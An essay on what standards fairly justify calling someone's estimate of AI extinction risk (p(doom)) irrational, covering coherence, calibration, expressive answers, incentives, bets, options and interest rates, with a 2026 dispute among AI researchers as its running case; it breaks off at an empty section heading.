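# Fair standards for judging how people reason about AI risk

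## What it means to call a view of AI risk irrational

Researchers, executives and commentators disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Many of them give a probability, known in the field as p(doom), that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Published estimates range from well under 1% to above 99%. People at one end of this range tend to call people at the other end irrational, usually without saying which standard of reasoning those people have broken.

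The dispute reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), backed him on X. According to the CBS News report *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, a hypothetical AI more intelligent than the smartest humans. Financial Express reported that the estimate was Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's, and that he considered the risk from present models low.

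Many people took the post for a blunder, or for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's planned stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Others criticized the number. The Spanish technology site Xataka, in *Están jugando con nuestras vidas*, said the figure means nothing and could as easily be 90% or 0%. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, called it "wildly irresponsible" to publish such a number without evidence. By contrast, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

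### The figures in dispute

One much-quoted pair of numbers comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 participants between June and October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk, and the others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts. Participants estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100 and were offered money for persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

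The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median expert put it at about 3%, roughly eight times as high. For extinction from any cause, the two groups' medians were 1% and 6%. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the groups disagreed most about AI.

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters may partly reflect differences in who signed up and stayed. Readers commenting on that announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. They also quoted the full report, which says that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, members of a movement that has long considered AI one of the gravest dangers. These differences don't show that 3% is too high. The tournament also ended before the release of ChatGPT,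 so neither estimate reflects what AI systems have done since.

In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, invited a much larger population to take part in a survey: 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. The main question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the wording of the 2023 round, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces. A quarter of respondents answered 1% or less, the median answer was 10%, and a quarter answered 25% or more.

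Richard Hanania, a commentator who reported those quartiles, concluded that the field cannot agree on anything. He is right that respondents disagreed widely about the size of the risk, since the quartiles differ 25-fold. But about three in four respondents gave at least 1%, so only a minority of them dismissed the risk outright. It is harder to say how well the respondents represent the field. The survey probably underweights researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less in the venues that AI Impacts drew on. The wording of the question also affected the answers. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the researchers put the question. When the organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard put an adapted version to their audience,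 the mean answer was 50.5%, which mostly reflects who attends such events.

People gave these numbers in answer to different questions, and those who quote them tend to leave the questions out. Two more insiders, from the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), appear below.

| Source of the estimate | Figure | Event | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
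| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| XPT superforecasters, median | 0.38% | human extinction from AI | by 2100 |
| XPT experts, median | about 3% | human extinction from AI | by 2100 |
| AI Impacts respondents, quartiles | 1%, 10%, 25% | extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | none |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | about 50% | human extinction | none stated |
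| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | human extinction | within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Hubinger's 10% and the survey's median of 10% may not reflect agreement, because survey respondents could have had outcomes in mind other than the death of everyone by 2036. A respondent who answered 10% might give that particular outcome 1%. Hubinger and the median superforecaster do disagree. Anyone who puts extinction by 2036 above 10% must also put extinction by 2100 above 10%, and the median superforecaster put the latter at 0.38%, less than a twenty-fifth of that.

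### Credences and four standards for judging them

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that guides what a person expects and does. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain takes an umbrella and is a little surprised if the afternoon is dry. Gold criticizes the extinction estimates as "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment" (a prior is the probability a person starts from before new evidence comes in). The description is right, but every credence is subjective in this sense, including the low ones, and Gold himself allows that such numbers can help people compare beliefs and update them. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent modern neural networks, gives 10% to 20% but calls all such estimates wild guesses, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Whether such guesses should carry any weight in policy is a separate question,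 and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) argues that they should not.

A critic who finds fault with a credence can appeal to at least four standards.

A person's credences are coherent when they are consistent with one another under the laws of probability. A man who is 70% sure of rain on Saturday and 50% sure of rain at some point that weekend has made a mistake, because rain on Saturday is rain that weekend. Anyone can spot the error without knowing any meteorology, which makes coherence attractive to critics of views about the future. The general rule is that if A cannot happen without B, then P(A) must not exceed P(B). But coherence only compares credences with one another, so a critic cannot use it to fault Hubinger's single estimate until he states a second one. Coherence also doesn't make beliefs reasonable,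 since a person could hold a perfectly consistent set of absurd ones.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited. Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test forecasts of everybody's death.

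A simple rule of judgment is ecologically rational if it fits the environment in which a person uses it. The rule "choose the fuller of two restaurants" works well in a neighbourhood where the diners are regulars who have tried both, but less well beside a motorway, where the fuller restaurant may just be the one where a coach stopped. Whether the rule is rational therefore depends on where someone uses it. Many optimists about AI rely on a similar rule. They point to nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug, where people fixed the problems as they emerged and the predicted disaster never came, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The rule is a good one if AI shares the features that let people cope in those cases.

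A procedural standard concerns how someone gathers and weighs evidence, whatever they conclude. Someone who buys a used car without opening the bonnet has been careless, even if the car then runs for ten years. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he did not know how worried he ought to be, that he had thought much less about AI extinction than about climate change, and that very intelligent people disagreed with him. So he set out to think it through. Readers on either side of the AI dispute should approve of that conduct, even before they learn what he concludes.

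A person may do well by one of these standards and badly by another. For example, a forecaster with an excellent record on elections might have spent only ten minutes thinking about AI risk.

### False, unsupported, badly reasoned

People use "irrational" for three different complaints: that a belief is false, that the evidence does not support it, and that the person reasoned badly in reaching it. Suppose a woman tells a friend that the 8:15 train will be late. If the railway has announced delays but the train arrives on time, her belief was false, though she had good reason to hold it. If she relied only on a dream and the train is late, her belief was true but unsupported. If she relied on the dream while the railway's notice sat unread on her phone, the available evidence supported her belief, but she reasoned as badly as if there had been no notice.

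All three complaints turn up in the AI dispute, in both directions. When Newport predicts "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he is saying that the worried are wrong about the world. Christiano makes the opposite claim: if people build superintelligence without much better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it for good. If he is right, then Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, was wrong to say "I don't see how [ASI] can lead to human extinction" (quoted in *ASI existential risk*; ASI is artificial superintelligence). Neither prediction implies that anyone is irrational, because people often get things wrong for respectable reasons. A probability is also hard to prove false. If everyone is alive in 2036, that will not refute an estimate of 10%, which gave that outcome a 90% chance.

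Gold's complaint is about support, and so is Shendruk's. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), Shendruk objects that no data support the 10%. But people who are not worried about AI risk have no better data, so it is unfair to make this complaint only against those who are. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent sceptic, says that any guess is a wild one, and also that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The second remark ranks the probabilities of two events that have never happened. LeCun may have good arguments for this ranking, as Hubinger may for his 10%, and we can find out by examining them.

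Complaints about reasoning are more personal. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, suspects that "a general foreboding about the future coupled with motivated reasoning" lies behind the worry. Coxon, from the other side, wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". To support either remark, a critic would need to know something about how particular people formed their views, and a strong argument about AI itself is no substitute. Most of the errors come from treating it as one, as when someone presents an argument that extinction is unlikely as though it were a finding about the temperament of the people who fear it, or concludes from an argument that the danger is grave that anyone who is calm has not been paying attention.

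### Four conditions for a fair charge

Calling a view of AI risk irrational, rather than just disagreeing with it, is fair if four conditions hold. The standard of reasoning that the view is said to violate applies to that kind of judgment, and a person with ordinary human limits could meet it. Someone other than the person who holds the view can check that it violates the standard, and the critic accepts the same standard for their own side.

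Many charges of irrationality fail the condition that the standard must apply to the case. Nobody can show that Hubinger, or the superforecasters who said 0.38%, are badly calibrated about human extinction, because there is no series of outcomes to count. Coherence applies to anyone who has several credences on related matters, so it applies much less to Gowers, who says he does not know what to think and has given no estimate.

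The condition about human limits rests on the principle that a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it, which philosophers call "ought implies can". In *Without Good Reason* (1996), the philosopher Edward Stein examined how the principle applies to reasoning. Thirty independent yes-or-no beliefs allow 2³⁰ combinations of true and false, which is more than a billion, and people hold far more than thirty beliefs. No one could check them all for coherence by running through the combinations, so a person is not to blame merely because some of their opinions contradict each other. The principle does not excuse contradictions that a person could easily have found, such as one between two numbers they published in the same month. Even when inconsistency is excusable, a perfectly coherent reasoner would still be doing better than the rest of us.

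The principle applies differently to the two parts of Gold's criticism in the September dispute. Gold observes that nobody has witnessed an extinction by AI. Nobody could have survived one to record it, so it would be unfair to blame Hubinger for lacking such data. But Gold also asks people like Hubinger to give their warnings without a number, which anyone can do. That request meets this condition but still has to meet the others.

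Anyone can verify some breaches. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's words, "within the next decade", but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030, which cuts the period by more than half and makes his claim much more extreme. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* errs in the other direction, giving the tournament's estimate of AI extinction as "near 3 per cent". That was the experts' figure, and the article omits the superforecasters' much lower one. Both are small procedural faults, but readers can check them against the text, which they can't do with a charge of foreboding or of failing to internalise the stakes. To make such a charge checkable, a critic needs public evidence, such as conflicting statements by the same person or an objection that the person acknowledged and never answered.

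The demand that critics accept their own standard matters most in this dispute, because people often apply their standards selectively. Gold discounts Hubinger partly for inexperience, noting that he left college in 2019. If long experience counts, then Hinton's 10% to 20% deserves more weight, and so does LeCun's scorn. Worried people who cite the median of 10% among AI researchers have to count the superforecasters' 0.38% as well. Unworried people who prefer the superforecasters need to explain why about half of the researchers who replied to AI Impacts said 10% or more. Xataka's article, though blunt, meets the demand fairly well, because its writer calls the 10% empty without offering a lower figure and grants that the concern inside the companies is real.

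## Finding out whether a stated p(doom) is a belief or a signal

Before criticising a p(doom), a critic needs to know what event the number refers to and whether the speaker believes the number. Someone who says "50%" may be reporting a credence, showing which side they are on, admitting that they have no idea, or trying to sell something. An answer given to show an attitude or an allegiance is called an expressive response. It makes no sense to call such an answer badly calibrated, because it isn't an estimate.

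### The event, the deadline and the conditions

People use "p(doom)" to mean so many things that they often misunderstand one another, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*. Published estimates differ in the event, deadline and conditions they assume. Some people estimate the chance of catastrophe if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, while others also allow for the chance that nobody builds it. One reader of the post added that the number usually leaves out what people do about the danger. That makes it look like a constant of physics, when good regulation might lower it a great deal.

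Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 and a 90% chance by 2100. She thinks that if AGI arrives, there is a 75% chance that people will make a serious effort to stay in control. She puts the chance that they lose control for good at 20% if they make that effort and 60% if they don't. Her overall chance of losing control, given AGI, is therefore 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. She also thinks that a third of such losses would end in extinction, and that any disaster would follow soon after AGI. These estimates let her answer five different questions.

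| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Permanent loss of control, given AGI and no serious effort to prevent it | 60% |
| Permanent loss of control, given AGI | 30% |
| Permanent loss of control by 2100 | 27% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 9% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2035 | 5% |

A journalist could print any of these as her p(doom). Someone who found the 60% in one interview and the 5% in another might wrongly accuse her of contradicting herself or of softening her view for a different audience.

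Real estimates have the same structure. The anonymous essay *In partial defence of p(doom)* puts the figure at about 80% and attributes most of the other 20% to the chance that the US government stops everyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. Its figure if no government steps in must therefore be well above 80%. The essay also credits Geoffrey Hinton with a figure above 50%, whereas Axios gave his estimate as 10% to 20%. Both could be right if he bases the higher figure on the arguments alone and the lower one allows for the people who disagree with him.

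Coxon's statements also need careful reading. In his resignation post he wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and gave no probability. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he "tightened the clock" in later interviews, citing his statement to the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of next year. But losing control in 2027 is a different event from extinction by 2030, and could lead to it. He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. A columnist in The Irish Times then credited the "whistleblower" with a forecast of a more than 10% chance that everyone dies by the next World Cup, in 2030. That forecast came from Hubinger, who gave a deadline ten years away.

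### Telling a credence from an expressive response

Political scientists have studied expressive responding by paying people to be accurate. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree, such as how unemployment had changed under a particular president. When they offered small payments for correct answers, the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. It shrank further when they also paid people for admitting that they didn't know. So much of the apparent disagreement came from people who were expressing support for their party, or who gave the party's answer because they didn't know.

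Researchers can't use this method on p(doom), because nobody could collect a payment for correctly predicting extinction. But there is some reason to suspect that people on both sides give expressive answers. The Forum post claims that many people now use a high p(doom) to signal belonging, and it mentions a Twitter joke that too low a number gets you shut out of "the EA cuddle pile" (EA is effective altruism). *In partial defence of p(doom)* says that someone at a frontier company who gives a number below 1% is probably unfamiliar with the arguments or "maybe dumb in some ways". Anyone who expects to be judged this way has a reason to give a higher number. Among people who want AI to advance faster, rejecting the number can also signal belonging. According to the Forum post, they call p(doom) meaningless but accept everyday probabilities that rest on no better data.

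A round number can also express ignorance. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, found that people who answer "50" on a probability scale often mean "fifty-fifty" in the colloquial sense of having no idea. Averaging in such answers raises the estimate for any unlikely event. Low numbers may be similarly misleading, since "0.1%" can be a polite way of dismissing the risk.

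Follow-up questions help to identify these cases. A credence should stay roughly the same when someone rewords the question, and should change when the event or deadline changes. If someone gives 50% for extinction by 2100, for extinction by 2040, and for a loss of control that people survive, he probably means that he doesn't know. If someone says 0.1%, we can ask whether she thinks AI is less dangerous than another risk she would also put at 0.1%. Small shifts prove little, because even sincere people's survey answers vary with the response format.

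A credence is also connected to a person's other beliefs. For example, NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reports that Hubinger worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. We can infer that he must also believe superintelligence has a substantial chance of arriving within ten years, and that a slowdown in AI research might make him less worried. Likewise, someone who puts extinction at 0.1% must think either that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive or that people would almost certainly survive it, and should be able to say which. If someone can't connect their number to anything else they believe, it may be a slogan.

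The remaining tests are based on what people do and what they lose by stating their views. These are the tests that critics used most in 2026, and they are easy to misuse. An action is evidence of a belief only to the extent that someone who lacked the belief would have acted differently.

### Are the warnings marketing?

The suspicion that the September warnings were fear marketing has some logic, since saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who has written a book on prediction, told The Irish Times that for some people "it might be a marketing strategy, at least in part".

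The newsletter Big Technology rejects the charge that the warnings are marketing. It argues that politicians responded to them by calling for hearings and pauses, while the companies need fast growth to justify their valuations and are preparing to sell shares to the public. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," it wrote. But plenty of marketing fails, so a bad result doesn't reveal what someone intended. The researchers' own statements are better evidence. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic was not clearly on track to align superintelligence, and Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving what models can do. It is hard to see why anyone would write either sentence to sell Anthropic's products.

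Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. If so, their public statements understate their fear, whereas the marketing charge implies that they exaggerate it. But Coxon is one witness, and he was arguing a case. Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, which supports part of the claim.

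A person can profit from stating a high p(doom) and still believe it. A dentist who recommends check-ups makes money from the advice and usually believes it. Companies and investors also profit from public calm about AI, because calm makes regulation less likely, so anyone who dismisses warnings because of who gains from them should treat the industry's reassurances the same way. The motive doesn't affect whether the claim is true in either case.

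### What Coxon gave up

Coxon answered the marketing charge by saying he had left money behind. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he quit Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares outright. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but NDTV reported that he had spent all three at Anthropic, which would undermine his argument.

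Coxon gave up his shares, which is good but not conclusive evidence that he was sincere. A cynic might also have quit, because whistleblowers can benefit too. Big Technology lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, and Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. But a cynic would have had reason to wait two months and get both the shares and the fame, unless the fame depended on timing or the shares meant little to him.

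Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, but this financial interest hardly counts against him, since he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly too, and a ban on improving models would probably lower the value of its shares. His interviews also contain concessions that somebody who wanted only attention would have left out. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, and that its staff sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

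But we can infer very little from the sacrifice about how likely he thinks extinction is. One person might refuse to take part in something they gave a 3% chance of killing everyone, and another might refuse at 60%. We also can't conclude that researchers who keep their shares are insincere. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic despite his estimate. By Coxon's own account, people there stay because they think nobody else will act responsibly. If Hubinger believes his work makes a good outcome more likely, his fear is a reason for staying. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and presumably received their shares. They may have become worried later in their careers.

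### Pensions and put options

The Irish Times column asked why anyone would invest in a pension when there is a more than 10% chance that everyone will soon be dead. The answer depends on the size and timing of the risk. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year. If the risk stayed at that level for thirty years, the world would have a 73% chance of surviving, so a saver who plans to retire then should value her pension 27% less. Saving is still a good deal if her employer matches her contributions, and being old and poor in a world that survived would be miserable. People already save for pensions knowing they might die before collecting them.

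The argument is stronger against a much higher estimate. Marcus Williams's estimate of 70% within three years, for example, is about 33% a year. At that rate, saving for a pension makes little sense for someone who cares only about their own income. But his estimate assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so he could reasonably have a pension if he thinks either is likely.

The economist Tyler Cowen proposed a stock-market test in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026). He argued that people worried about AI risk should spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts, contracts that pay out if share prices fall far below their current level. They could keep the rest of their money in ordinary investments. Because few of them do this, he suspects that "deep down" they know things won't be so bad.

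Cowen was answering Tom Chivers, who thinks that AI will most likely boost the economy enormously but might kill everyone. On that view, betting against shares loses money if the economy booms and is pointless if everyone dies. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) makes a related point more precisely. It shows that the relative price of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on the futures in which the payment still matters to investors. No payment matters after extinction, so a higher chance of sudden extinction lowers the value of a put and a government bond in the same proportion and gives nobody a reason to sell one and buy the other.

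So Cowen's test works only if a visible crisis comes before the end, giving people time to cash in their puts. He thinks most bad scenarios include one. When someone replied that AI systems would control all infrastructure before people began to worry, Cowen pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) that the person was already worried. If the evidence persuades them now, more evidence should persuade investors later. This is a good objection to anyone who expects the danger to become steadily more obvious. It is weaker against Chivers, because investors who see more capable AI might push share prices up until very late.

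Even if a market crash always comes before extinction, whether someone should buy puts depends on how likely she thinks extinction is. Suppose a put pays twenty times its price in a crash. If she estimates the risk of extinction at 1% a year, she should expect an extra 20 cents for every dollar she spends on puts, beyond the expected payout from other crashes, which the market already prices in. That may not cover what sellers charge for providing the insurance. At 33% a year, the extra is $6.60, and refusing to buy would be strange.

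Critics of Cowen also disagree with him about what worried people should expect share prices to do. According to *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), advanced AI has an ambiguous effect on share prices, since expected growth may raise them and the fear of extinction lowers them. In the simplest valuation formula, the shares of a company that pays out all its profits are worth 1/(r − g) times a year's profits, where r is the return investors require and g is how fast profits grow. With r at 7% and g at 3%, the shares are worth 25 times profits. A 1% annual risk of extinction reduces this to 20, but one extra percentage point of growth brings it back to 25. Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and is very worried about AI, calculated a value of about 20 times profits, in line with the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

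Strange Loop Canon reports that some worried people say they did act on their beliefs, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Those purchases show confidence that AI will grow, which many optimists share, but not a belief that it will cause extinction, so Cowen is right that they don't answer him. But most people never buy puts, whatever they fear, so not having bought any is weak evidence of what someone believes. Unworried people could equally be selling cheap insurance against an AI crash, and hardly anyone takes their failure to do so as a sign that they are secretly worried.

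### What interest rates can tell us

Chow and colleagues proposed a better version of the market test, based on how much people save overall. Investors who expected to be far richer in future would have less reason to save, and those who expected to be dead would have even less. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. In the simplest model, r = ρ + g/σ, where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is consumption growth, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and σ is how willing they are to shift spending between years. The risk of extinction makes ρ larger.

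With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth at 1%, the real rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. When Chow and colleagues first set out the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, they noted that real rates over thirty to fifty years were low, and concluded from this that either transformative AI is a long way off or the market is badly wrong about it.

We couldn't tell from a high interest rate whether investors expected extinction or riches, because both raise it. Even if every investor held a belief like Hubinger's, we might not be able to detect it in the rate. In this model, an annual extinction risk of 1% raises the rate by about one percentage point, which would be easy to confuse with the effect of government borrowing or a change in inflation policy. If investors expected Williams's 33% a year, the effect would be impossible to overlook.

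More recent evidence has made interest rates harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner. In a simple model, the average release corresponds to a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance. If that were the right explanation, faster AI progress would have made investors think such outcomes less likely.

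Investors may instead have expected slower growth in consumption, or AI may be moving wealth towards rich households that save more. Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), built a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields move in opposite directions depending on whether a company publishes its model for anyone to download. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't distinguish between the explanations, though they think investors do take transformative AI seriously. So a worried person can't cite the movements in yields as proof that investors are afraid, any more than an unworried person can cite low rates as proof that the market has considered extinction and dismissed it.

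### Betting on the end of the world

A bet on extinction can work if the optimist pays first, because the pessimist could not collect after winning. Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks the danger fanciful, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of it, made such a bet in 2017. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth, so the bet covers extinction but not a loss of control that people survive.

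Yudkowsky makes money on average if his p(doom) for that event is above the break-even point. The bet runs for about thirteen years, so if d is the rate at which he discounts future money after inflation, he breaks even when

100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + d)¹³.

The value of p is 50% at a discount rate of zero, about 35% at 2%, and about 6% at 5%. At roughly 5.5%, the two payments are worth the same even if the world is certain to survive, which is why Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

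Someone who discounts at 5% could therefore accept Yudkowsky's side while thinking that extinction by 2030 has only a 10% chance. Caplan says he thinks extinction is nearly impossible, but his willingness to pay doesn't show this, because at a discount rate of 2% he would come out ahead on average even with a p(doom) of 30%. Yudkowsky himself warned against reading much into the bet. He had just lost two large bets while Caplan kept winning his, and he wrote that he wanted to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" to help the world survive.

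Caplan has since made the same kind of bet with Greg Colbourn, paying $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, due on the same date as in the first bet (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). The shorter wait makes this bet more informative. The table compares the two bets' break-even points, assuming that the second has 3.7 years to run.

| Real discount rate | Yudkowsky's break-even p(doom), 2017 bet | Colbourn's break-even p(doom), 2026 bet |
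|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | any p(doom) will do | 29% |

A person with a p(doom) of 10% would have to discount future money at about 17% a year to accept Colbourn's side of the bet. That is possible for someone short of cash, but otherwise accepting suggests a high credence in extinction before 2030. The small stake of $250 weakens this evidence, since a person might pay that much to draw attention to the danger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% by 2100 but only 5% by 2030 would sensibly decline the bet.

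Caplan adds that he has never met a worried person who was borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, which he thinks they obviously would do if they were serious. Most worried people could be serious and still have good reason not to borrow. Someone who expects a 1% annual risk of extinction would be foolish to take out a loan at 6% above inflation because of it, since she will almost certainly have to repay. Even someone with a very high estimate may prefer to spend their last years trying to prevent the disaster. An earlier Econlib post (2016) went further and called people who refuse to bet on their beliefs "knaves". A reader replied that a person can be confident and still hate losing money.

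### How much conduct can show

To infer what someone believes from what they do, we need to know what they want, how they value the future and what else they could have done. Coxon and Hubinger agreed publicly about the danger, yet one resigned and the other stayed. Their different choices can be explained by the disagreement among people in their position about whether staying helps. Because so many other things affect a decision, we can usually infer only a broad range of credences from an action, as with the 2017 bet.

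The larger and nearer the risk someone states, the fewer choices are consistent with believing it. A person who gives 90% for extinction by 2030 has reason to change nearly everything about how they handle money, so it would be fair to ask why they are paying extra into a pension they can't touch until 2050. There may be a good answer, such as an employer who makes the payments automatically. If there isn't, we should suspect that they don't believe the number. It would be unfair to ask this of someone who says 10% by 2036, because they could sensibly make those payments.

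People who say they are unworried can also fail the test. Véliz mentions technology executives with bunkers. If one of them tells the public that the chance of an AI catastrophe is negligible, but has built a bunker because of AI, his reassurance is probably insincere. We would have to find out why he built it, though, since he may be afraid of a pandemic or a nuclear war.

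## Testing an estimate for consistency with itself

A critic can usually infer only a broad range of possible credences from a person's conduct. If the person has stated several probabilities, the critic can also check whether they are consistent with one another, using only the laws of probability.

Under those laws, no credence can be lower than 0, and something certain has a credence of 1. If two events cannot both happen, the credence that one or the other will happen is the sum of their credences, so someone who gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance must give survival 90%. To find the credence that two steps, A and B, both happen, we multiply the credence in A by the credence in B given A.

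### The Dutch book

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s used betting to argue that a person's credences should obey the laws of probability. If the credences break these laws, there is a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that the person would consider fair one by one but that together lose money whatever happens.

Suppose a man thinks humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct by 2050 and a 5% chance by 2100. He must then give it a 90% chance of surviving past 2050 and a 95% chance of surviving past 2100. Imagine two tickets that each pay the holder or his heirs $100, one if people still exist after 2050 and the other if they still exist after 2100. Leaving interest aside, he should consider $90 a fair price for the 2050 ticket and $95 for the 2100 one. A bookmaker could then sell him the 2100 ticket for $95 and buy the 2050 ticket from him for $90, leaving him $5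 down.

If humanity survives past 2100, he pays out $100 and collects $100, so he loses $5. If everyone dies before 2050, neither ticket pays and he also loses $5. If everyone dies between the two dates, he pays $100 on the ticket he sold and collects nothing on the one he bought, so he loses $105. John Kemeny proved the converse in 1955, that no bookmaker can guarantee a loss for someone whose credences obey the laws of probability.

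Even if the man refuses to bet, he has made a mistake, because he values the 2100 ticket more than the 2050 ticket, and the 2100 ticket pays only in futures where the 2050 ticket also pays. He could fix this by raising his estimate for 2100 or lowering the one for 2050, so a critic can't conclude from the mistake that AI is safer or more dangerous than he thinks.

### Why 0.1% and 99% can both be coherent

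A forecaster who gives extinction by 2100 a 0.1% chance and survival a 99.9% chance is coherent, and so is one who gives extinction 99% and survival 1%. Either could add hundreds of further estimates and stay coherent by choosing the new numbers to fit the old ones. At least one of them is badly wrong, but we can't use the laws of probability to determine which.

A milder version of this has happened. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described it in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Yet both groups thought it likely (88% and 90%) that by then AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains.

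Checking for coherence can't settle their dispute, but it helps show where they disagree. If we treat each group as one person, the sceptics must think the chance of extinction by 2100, given such AI, is at most 0.1/90, or about one in 900. The worried group must put the same chance between 15% and 28%. So they disagree about what powerful AI would do, and hardly at all about whether it is coming this century.

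### Which inconsistencies it is fair to criticise

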